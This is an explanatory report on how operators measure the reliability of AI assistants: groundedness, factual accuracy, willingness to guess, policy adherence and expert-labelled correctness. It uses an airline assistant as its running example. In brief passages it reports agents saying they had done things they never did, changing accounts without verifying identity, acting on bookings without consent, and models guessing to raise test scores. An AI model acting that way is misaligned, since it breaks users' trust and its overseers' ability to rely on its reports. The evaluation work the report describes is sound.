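To score groundedness, a program or judge splits the answer into separate claims and checks whether the documents entail each one. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim.

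Suppose the help page reads: "Vouchers are valid for 12 months from issue. Passengers can use them for flights but not for baggage fees." The assistant replies that the voucher lasts a year from issue, that it covers flights and baggage fees, and that the passenger can give it to a friend.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The voucher lasts a year from issue | Supported, in different words |
| It covers flights | Supported |
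| It covers baggage fees | Contradicted |
| The passenger can give it to a friend | Neither supported nor contradicted |

Two of the four claims lack support, so the rate is 50%. If the assistant had added another six accurate statements from the page, the rate would have fallen to 20%, though the passenger would still have received the same bad advice. An operator can guard against this by also counting answers that contain at least one unsupported claim.

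Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. "You can change this ticket if it is flexible" is true, but a careless split produces the claim "You can change this ticket", which may be false. The split has to keep each claim's conditions and replace words like "it" with what they refer to.

The operator must also decide how to treat claims like the one about the friend. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses different standards in different tests. In its test on long medical records, an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record, so an answer that adds an unsupported claim could pass. In its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The stricter standard suits work that a client will rely on.

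Counting citations can't replace this check. In a third test, of office work, Artificial Analysis doesn't show the judge the files that a report cites. It tells the judge to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a citation because the judge can't open the source. A model could do well on that criterion while citing pages that contradict its report.

A groundedness rate also includes the judge's false alarms, which matter most when few claims are unsupported. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 78% would flag about 23%. Those figures are in line with the balanced accuracy that Kumar and colleagues measured when judges saw the documents. Ordinary claims may be easier to judge than those in that test, but an operator has to label a sample to find out.

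Small differences between models call for the same caution. The 1.4% for GPT-5 comes from Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents. TechRadar reported that Vectara's figure for the older GPT-4o was 1.49%. The difference is about one summary in 1,100, which a slight bias in the scoring could produce.

### Warning signs that need no labels

When the log holds no documents, an operator can look for signs that the model was unsure. The best-known method is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The operator asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

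Suppose the airline asks its assistant ten times how long a voucher lasts. Five answers say "12 months" or "one year", three say "six months" and two say "90 days". A judge puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "12 months" and "one year" go together. The entropy depends on the share p of answers in each group:

entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

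The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had meant the same thing and 2.30 if each had meant something different. Grouping by meaning matters because a model can express one fact in many ways, and comparing only the wording would count those variations as uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one wrong answer and one right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

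The method can find only errors that vary between answers. If the assistant learned the 12-month rule in training and the airline has since changed it, all ten answers may say 12 months, giving an entropy of 0 even though every answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues said explicitly that they were targeting arbitrary errors, not ones that a model has learned consistently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models also sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy among other methods, to questions they could answer correctly when the prompt was slightly different.

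High entropy doesn't always mean an error either, since a question like "What should I see in Rome?" has many good answers. A log normally stores only one answer to each question, so the operator has to run the model again to measure entropy, ten times per question in this example. That may be worthwhile for choosing which answers an expert should read first, but turning entropy into an error rate requires labels.

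### Truth in the world

To measure factual accuracy on ordinary requests, someone has to compare the answers with evidence from outside the log. OpenAI gave this job to a judge with web access. For the GPT-5 card, the models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and the judge looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives the results:

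| Model | Share of claims that were wrong | Share of responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3 (last column), so it didn't lower its error rate by padding the same errors with more true statements.

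To check the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the judge had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. That would be poor agreement on a random sample of claims, because a judge that called every claim true would agree with an accurate reader on roughly 87–95% of them. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the claims, and a sample with many disputed claims would lower the figure. When its staff examined the disagreements, they found the judge tended to catch real errors people had missed. This supports using the judge, but the comparison can't detect errors that both the judge and the people missed, or claims the judge never extracted.

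OpenAI described its procedure in more detail for two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. The model o3 first listed every factual claim in a response that was relevant to the prompt. It then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. o3 was judging its own answers as well as those of its successor, GPT-5. Model judges tend to favour their own family, but any bias o3 had towards itself would have made GPT-5's lead look smaller.

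The error rate can depend heavily on how the operator treats "unsure" claims. If the judge marks 85 of 100 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 5% if the unsure claims are all counted as true and 15% if they are all counted as false. Unsure claims are likely to be about obscure subjects, which models know least about, so leaving them out will probably make the model look better than it is.

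Rates from different dates may not be comparable, even when they describe the same model. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 lists GPT-5 Thinking as making wrong claims 1.1% of the time and major errors in 7.3% of responses. The first rate is three-quarters lower than in the GPT-5 card, and the second is half as high again. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns against comparing safety scores across cards because the judges and datasets change, and these rates need the same caution. Companies may also revise figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI kept changing Astra's figures after the launch. Rates are useful for comparing models when the same judge has scored them on the same prompts.

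OpenAI also tests models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Its October 2026 card for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has separate sections for hallucinations and user-flagged cases. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI announced 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. It also announced a 52.5% fall on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

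Testing a new model on conversations that users flagged can overstate its improvement. Suppose a model answers each of a set of questions wrongly half the time, at random. Users flag only the wrong answers, so rerunning the same model on the flagged questions would halve the errors without any improvement. A fair test generates new answers from both the old and new models on the same questions. Even then, the sample favours questions that the old model tended to get wrong, and it leaves out errors that users didn't notice.

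The airline could use a web-searching judge for questions about visa rules or airport transfers, but not for questions about a passenger's own ticket, because the booking isn't on the web.

### Questions with known answers

An operator can use logs to count how often a model declines to answer, but not how often it should have declined. To measure willingness to guess, they need questions with known answers, including many that the model can't answer correctly.

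Suppose a model faces 100 such questions. It gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. Its error rate is 30/100, or 30%. Its rate of guessing when not correct is:

30 / (30 + 20) = 60%

Both figures describe the same answers. The 60% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It isn't the share of the model's answers that were false, since only 30 of the 80 answers it gave were wrong.

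SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), of Google, found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in it. They cut it to 1,000 questions and corrected the answers to make SimpleQA Verified. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For the model in the example, these are 50% and 62.5%, which gives an F1 of 55.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score when SimpleQA Verified was released, by coincidence also 55.6.

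F1 discourages guessing only weakly. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it equals 2C / (N + A). One more guess with probability p of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator, so guessing raises the score on average whenever p is more than half the current F1. The model in the example would gain from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right.

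AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, reports guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law, and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). An airline could similarly generate hundreds of questions with known answers from its fare table, though an expert should check a sample for ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

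Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals, so the rate in the example is 60% rather than 30%. Models have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000.

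| Model | Effort setting | Rate of guessing when not correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

All of these figures come from Artificial Analysis. Those for GPT-6.2 are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort are from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the other two are from its page on the test. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon apparently guessed more at high effort than at medium, so operators should test the setting they plan to use.

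Anthropic's tests show similar behaviour in an earlier model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100 hard questions written by people. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%. It answered the other 27.0% wrongly, so it guessed on about 68% of the questions it didn't get right.

These tests grade an answer as right, wrong or declined, with at most one more category for partial answers. They give little credit for a hedged answer such as "I think it's 1987, but check", which may be the most useful reply when a model is fairly sure.

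### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing never lowers the expected score, however small p is, so developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

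OpenAI's SimpleQA results without web search illustrate the problem. The GPT-5 system card gives the percentages of questions answered correctly and incorrectly, and the other columns are calculated from these. The net score is the first percentage minus the second.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing when not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 15 |
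| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5 Thinking Mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). The net score has k = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. An airline that wants answers only when its assistant is at least 90% sure should set k = 9. The choice of k can change which model scores higher. GPT-5 Thinking scores higher than GPT-5 Thinking Mini when k is below about 2.4, which corresponds to a required confidence of about 70%. Above that, the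 smaller model scores higher because it declines much more often.

The paper also argues that some errors would remain under any scoring system. Facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can teach it to decline those questions, but only if declining scores better than guessing.

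One objection is that users may not want a model that declines to answer. In an article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Wei Xing (2025) argued that people would abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence properly would make each answer more expensive. Xing thought the extra expense could be justified where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine or finance. This objection is commercial and doesn't affect the argument about test scores. If it is right, changing the tests won't be enough, because users who prefer confident answers will still put pressure on companies.

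Later results suggest that models can guess less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly. The company's overall ranking now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding guesses, so the model with 50 right, 30 wrong and 20 declined would earn 5 points for accuracy and 2 for avoiding guesses. If it guessed at the 20 and got 5 of them right, it would earn 5.5 points, all for accuracy.

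A penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that the most cautious model wins. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a net score of only 13, mainly because it knew more than its rivals, and that hallucination rates remained high.

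### Why the rates can rank models differently

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version of AA-Omniscience, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, and on about 57% of those it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. That rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's and far above Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

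Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, but it also gave fewer right ones. It can't have been right on more than about two-thirds, or its net score would have matched the top three. An operator whose users check what they read might prefer Fable, which gives more right answers, while one whose users act on whatever they are told might prefer Argon. A low rate of guessing isn't enough on its own, because a model can achieve it by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to know many of the answers, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

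Ranking models by groundedness can give yet another order, because groundedness depends more on careful reading than on knowledge. Vectara found GPT-5 and GPT-4o almost equal on groundedness, but on realistic ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 Main had 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o. A small model that copies faithfully from a help page can be more grounded than a large one that adds true facts from memory.

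Groundedness and factual accuracy conflict when a document is wrong. If the help page still gives 12 months for vouchers, but a model has learned from a recent announcement that the period is now six, an answer of 12 months will score well on groundedness and badly on factual accuracy, while an answer of six will do the reverse. An airline that measures only groundedness would prefer the model that repeats the outdated page.

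## Policy adherence and correct use of tools

An assistant that repeats an outdated help page misinforms a passenger. If it can also use the booking system, it may change the passenger's flight or cancel their ticket because of the same mistake.

When the airline's assistant moved a basic economy passenger from Friday's flight to Saturday's, it made one tool call. The airline can check that call in five ways, which need more and more information:

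| Check | What settles it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The call has a valid format | A program, using the logged arguments and the tool's definition | Pass |
| The tool returned no error | A program, using the logged result | Pass |
| The tool and arguments fit the request | A judge that reads the conversation and any search results, or a human label if the request is ambiguous | Pass |
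| The policy permitted the action | A program or judge with the fare class and the rule then in force | Fail |
| The booking system ended in the right state | A program that compares the booking with a state someone has labelled correct | Fail |

The first two checks are practical to run on every call, but they catch only technical faults. A well-formed call can still contain another passenger's booking reference. A tool can also appear to succeed without doing what was intended, which *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a silent failure.

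The first four checks examine calls that the assistant made, so they miss calls it should have made but didn't. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 sometimes promised a user an action, got the user's agreement and never called the tool. A judge can find such cases by comparing the assistant's promises with its calls.

Tool calls that change a record deserve the most attention. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each extra deviation in such a call cut the odds of success by up to 92% on simulated airline tasks. At that rate, one deviation would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 24%.

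### Turning a written policy into tests

A policy document mixes rules that a program can check with rules that someone has to interpret. An airline's might include these:

| Rule | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Passengers can't change basic economy tickets | A program that reads the fare class and the tool's name |
| Any passenger may change a flight that the airline has moved by over two hours | A program with access to the flight schedule |
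| Get the passenger's explicit agreement before changing a booking | A judge that reads the messages before the call |
| Make reasonable allowances for bereaved passengers | A judge for clear cases and a supervisor for the rest |

The first two rules conflict when the airline moves a basic economy passenger's flight. The policy's owner has to decide which rule takes precedence, and the program has to apply that decision. Otherwise the program will flag changes that the airline meant to allow.

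The airline can also build some rules into its tools. If the booking tool blocks changes to basic economy tickets, the assistant can't break that rule, and the log will record how often it tried. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated test of customer service agents, enforces some rules through its tools and leaves others to the agent. The tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

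A language model can draft the list of rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts the explicit rules from an agent's instructions and tool definitions. From one set of airline instructions, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. Judges then check each conversation against the rules, at a cost of about two cents.

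When people checked ten of the rules AgentPex extracted, nine were accurate and one lacked a condition. A missing condition can cause a permitted exception to be counted as a breach, so someone who knows the policy should read the whole list. AgentPex may also put the same rule in two lists and penalise one mistake twice.

Evaluators should try each test on a known breach and on a similar action that the policy permits. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of policy decisions and found several that fail this trial. One scheduling task allows a gap of at most one hour between requests, but its checker accepted a two-hour gap because its limit was set to 24 hours. In another task, an agent must tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. The checker gave full credit to replies that had the right total but the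 wrong answer on whether the budget covered it.

A rule-checking program can give the right answer even when its logic is wrong. In one tax case, a program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, and the two errors cancelled out.

### Keeping the policy that was in force

Suppose the airline allowed one free change to each basic economy ticket until 31 May and banned all changes from 1 June. Its assistant changed 600 tickets once each in May and 10 in June. A judge with only the current policy would report 610 breaches, although only 10 were real. A judge with only the May policy would report none.

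The airline therefore has to keep dated copies of its policy, including temporary exceptions such as storm waivers. Without these copies, hiring a fares specialist to label old conversations won't help much, because the specialist would have to rely on memory.

The airline should also record which version of the policy the assistant had in its instructions. If the airline forgot to update the instructions on 1 June, the 10 changes broke its policy even though the assistant followed its instructions, and retraining the assistant wouldn't fix the problem.

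Xiao and Cai point out that an operator who corrects the answer key or checker can rescore stored answers, since the agent's task is the same. But if the operator changes the policy text that the agent reads, the agent has to produce new answers.

Sometimes the stored record has too little detail to be labelled consistently. In PolicyGuardBench, a collection of labelled agent records, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups in which identical inputs had conflicting labels. The summaries may have left out an important detail, or some labels may be wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the conflict alone.

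### τ-bench and end-state scoring

τ-bench showed how to test policy adherence without reading every conversation. It gives an agent a policy document, a set of tools and a customer played by another language model. The customer has written instructions about what to ask for and can't see the agent's tool calls. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

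For each task, a person writes down the changes that the agent should make to the database. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the result of those changes and that the agent's messages contain any required facts, such as a refund amount. The same label can be used to test every later model because the agent can take any route to the correct result.

This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer's instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, two agents could both act correctly and leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times to find such gaps. In a later check, they still traced 4 of 40 GPT-4o failures to errors or ambiguity in the task itself.

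The simulated customer can also cause errors. In a few of the conversations that Cao and colleagues read, the customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its 50 airline tasks. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its retail score by only 4 points, which suggests that common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it completed. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33% to 11%. An operator can run a test with and without the policy to check whether it measures policy adherence.

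A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The current version, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks in four fields, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). Its banking tasks are much harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Sierra, which makes the test, reports in its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, that GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving the model the right documents raised its completion rate only to 40%, so finding the policy was just part of the difficulty.

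By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% on the banking tasks, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, while leading models routinely scored above 80% on the older tasks. Several stronger models have come out since.

Nobody writes down the correct end state for each live request, so an operator can't score production conversations in this way. The operator can still search the live database for states the policy never allows. For example, a nightly program could list every basic economy ticket that was changed without a recorded exception, and it would have found the Saturday booking.

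### Succeeding every time

An assistant that handles a request correctly on Monday may get the same request wrong on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each attempt has a 0.8 chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998. Pass@k suits programming problems where tests can identify the attempt that worked, but a passenger normally gets only one attempt.

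To estimate pass^k, an operator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

Raising an agent's average score to the power k usually gives the wrong value for pass^k, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 0.80. GPT-5.5's banking score of 37.4% would imply a pass^4 of 2% if every task were equally hard, but ZenML reports an actual figure of 20.6%. The model therefore handles some requests dependably, and a bank might be able to limit it to those.

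Production logs can't supply pass^k, since the same request rarely recurs in the same circumstances. To measure it, the operator has to repeat each request in a test copy of its system.

Consistency has improved more slowly than average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months for consistency, resistance to small disruptions and ability to predict their own failures. It found only small gains on these measures despite rising accuracy.

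### Faulty answer keys and agents that do nothing

Faulty tasks in τ-bench's original airline set made agents look worse than they were. No agent on Princeton HAL's leaderboard scored above 58.8% on the full set of 50 tasks. After Princeton removed the 24 faulty tasks, the most consistent agent scored 83.1%, according to *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the removed tasks involved dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

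Sierra has since corrected tasks in response to outside audits, including one by Amazon. The telecom tasks seem to be in better condition. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones among 114 of them.

Other faults inflate agents' scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the original airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%, and 6% on the retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for example when a customer asks for a refund the policy doesn't allow, so leaving the database unchanged counts as a success. Because the do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, its pass^k stays at 38% for every k.

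Tests should keep tasks that require no change, because agents need to refuse some requests. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against simulated fraudsters, includes cases where the agent succeeds by refusing the request or passing it to someone else. An operator can report refusals separately from tasks that require a change, and check that the agent explained each refusal. Running an idle agent through the test first will show how high an agent can score by doing nothing.

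A checker can also misread good answers. In a tax test that Xiao and Cai examined, the checker deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting this fault and another that affected answers of zero raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, without any change to the answers.

Faulty labels do more damage when software learns from them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that an automated system for improving an agent's instructions deleted correct compliance rules because they conflicted with a corrupted label. In Wahi's current system, a judge can't approve a change that a mechanical check has rejected, but that check would still need correct labels to protect the right rules.

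### The right result with a broken rule

Suppose a passenger with a flexible ticket asks about Saturday flights, and the assistant moves the booking without asking first. The passenger is happy with the new booking, but the assistant broke the rule requiring explicit agreement, and the next passenger who asks may only be comparing times. An end-state score would count the exchange as a success, a weakness that Yao and colleagues acknowledged.

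Sharma and colleagues examined 58 conversations in which the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found at least one broken procedure in 48 of them (83%). This is less serious than it may sound, because Claude's most frequent breach across all its conversations was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which rarely does any harm. Another model, o4-mini, sometimes changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which is much more serious.

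Cao and colleagues used a stricter definition of success. GPT-5 acted as the judge and saw the policy, the task's answer key and the full conversation. It checked whether the agent:

- followed the policy
- described the policy accurately
- did what it said it had done
- reported data correctly
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

An agent succeeded only if it reached the right end state and passed all six checks:

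| Agent | Retail, end state only | Retail, with all checks | Airline, end state only | Airline, with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The checks disqualified between 27% and 78% of the original successes. They also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on retail tasks, so an operator who looked only at end states would have preferred the agent that broke more rules. GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 58% to 24%.

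Human reviewers checked 150 of the judge's findings, chosen at random, and confirmed 134 (89%). They also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had disqualified and agreed with 94–95% of those decisions. The breaches it reported were therefore usually real, but these checks don't measure how many it missed.

Sharma and colleagues did a much smaller check of their judge. Reviewers agreed with all 13 violations they checked, but they had seen the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. Even without that influence, all 13 flags could have been correct if about a fifth of the judge's flags overall were false.

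Judges may be less reliable at identifying the kind of failure than at judging whether one occurred. Reviewers checked every record in *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records with automatically produced labels. They changed only 5 "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, but 165 labels for the risk, the type of failure or the harm. An operator that wants to know which rules its assistant breaks most often should therefore have people check the category labels separately.

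Checking procedures can't replace checking outcomes, because an assistant can follow every step politely and still book the wrong flight. Sharma and colleagues compared pairs of conversations, one failed and one successful. Their judge's score for following the rules about replies was lower for the failed conversation in only 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Some rules may not be worth enforcing. Claude sometimes added up refunds itself when its instructions required a calculator tool. If Claude's sums are always right, the airline may decide to treat the rule as advice, but it should decide this before counting breaches.

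For the rules that remain, Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm the breach could do. They weight low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and calculate:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does something disastrous in 1%. Because averages can hide rare disasters, safety is kept out of the overall reliability score, and any decline in it is treated as violating a hard constraint.

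## Specialist correctness and the cost of expert labels

A program can check a booking against an airline's written fare rules, but doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and researchers work to standards that are only partly written down. Suppose a man who takes lisinopril and a diuretic for his blood pressure asks a health assistant whether he can use ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant says ibuprofen is a common choice and explains the dose. The reply is clear and polite, and he clicks thumbs up. But these three drugs together can injure the kidneys, and a careful doctor would have warned him.

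The man is unlikely to notice what the reply left out, and any damage may show up weeks later in a blood test that the assistant's log doesn't include. A judge might spot the interaction, but someone still has to decide whether a short reply must mention it and whether the assistant should have asked about his kidneys first. The answers depend on what competent doctors do, so the operator needs doctors to provide them, if only to check the judge.

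Other professions have the same problem. A weak research plan may take months to fail, and a plan to restructure a German office may look sound to a manager until the works council objects. In law, the aim is to be always correct rather than correct on average, as Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*.

### From a case to a label

The work starts with choosing cases. *PhysicianBench* (2026) adapts real consultations in which a family doctor asked a specialist a question, and uses patient records from Stanford with identities removed. Real records contain gaps and oddities that invented ones usually lack. Physicians then review each task in several rounds.

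Next, an expert writes a reference answer, or a rubric if many answers would do. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might give 10 points for warning about the kidneys, 5 for asking about existing kidney disease and 5 for suggesting another painkiller.

Raters agree more when criteria name specific content. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" still leaves someone to decide what counts as overstating. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), case-specific rubrics ranked doctors and AI systems fairly consistently, while general scales for skills such as explaining information clearly had poor reliability.

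The expert must also decide how the criteria combine. If points add up, a reply that omits the kidney warning but meets the other two criteria gets 10 out of 20, the same as a reply that gives only the warning. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, adds points this way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, instead sets thresholds that an answer has to reach.

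At least two experts should then grade each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it. If they discuss an answer before grading it, nobody can tell how much they would have disagreed. Adjudication comes afterwards, when the experts discuss their differences or a third expert decides.

Some medical tests skip part of this process. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) based its draft rubrics on the findings of published evidence reviews, and physicians are still checking the rubrics. Starting this way is cheaper, but the scores measure agreement with the reviews rather than with medical practice until the physicians finish.

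### HealthBench

According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. The typical conversation has 11 criteria. Models generated most of the conversations, so a HealthBench score doesn't measure how often a clinic's own assistant gives bad advice.

Its newest successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), is smaller and covers clinicians' own questions about care, documentation and research. The table draws on *InclusionMed* (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* for the newer test:

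| | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,000 | 525 |
| Users in the conversations | The public and health professionals | Clinicians |
| Source of the conversations | Mostly models | Physicians |
| Source of the rubrics | Physicians | Physicians, with several stages of adjudication |
| Score | Points for criteria met | The same, adjusted for length |

The length adjustment matters because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

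OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to test whether a judge could apply the original rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether one answer met one criterion, and in 94% of cases exactly two physicians gave a verdict. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

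GPT-4.1, the original judge, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". Each combines the share of the physicians' verdicts that the judge matched with the share of the judge's verdicts that the physicians matched. A judge that marked everything as met would score about 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues.

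Two judges can agree with physicians equally well and still give different scores. Gemma's score for one model was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure on the 34 criteria that many conversations share, yet Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for single conversations. Physicians graded only the shared criteria, so their verdicts can't show which judge is right about the rest. An operator should therefore compare HealthBench scores only if they come from the same judge.

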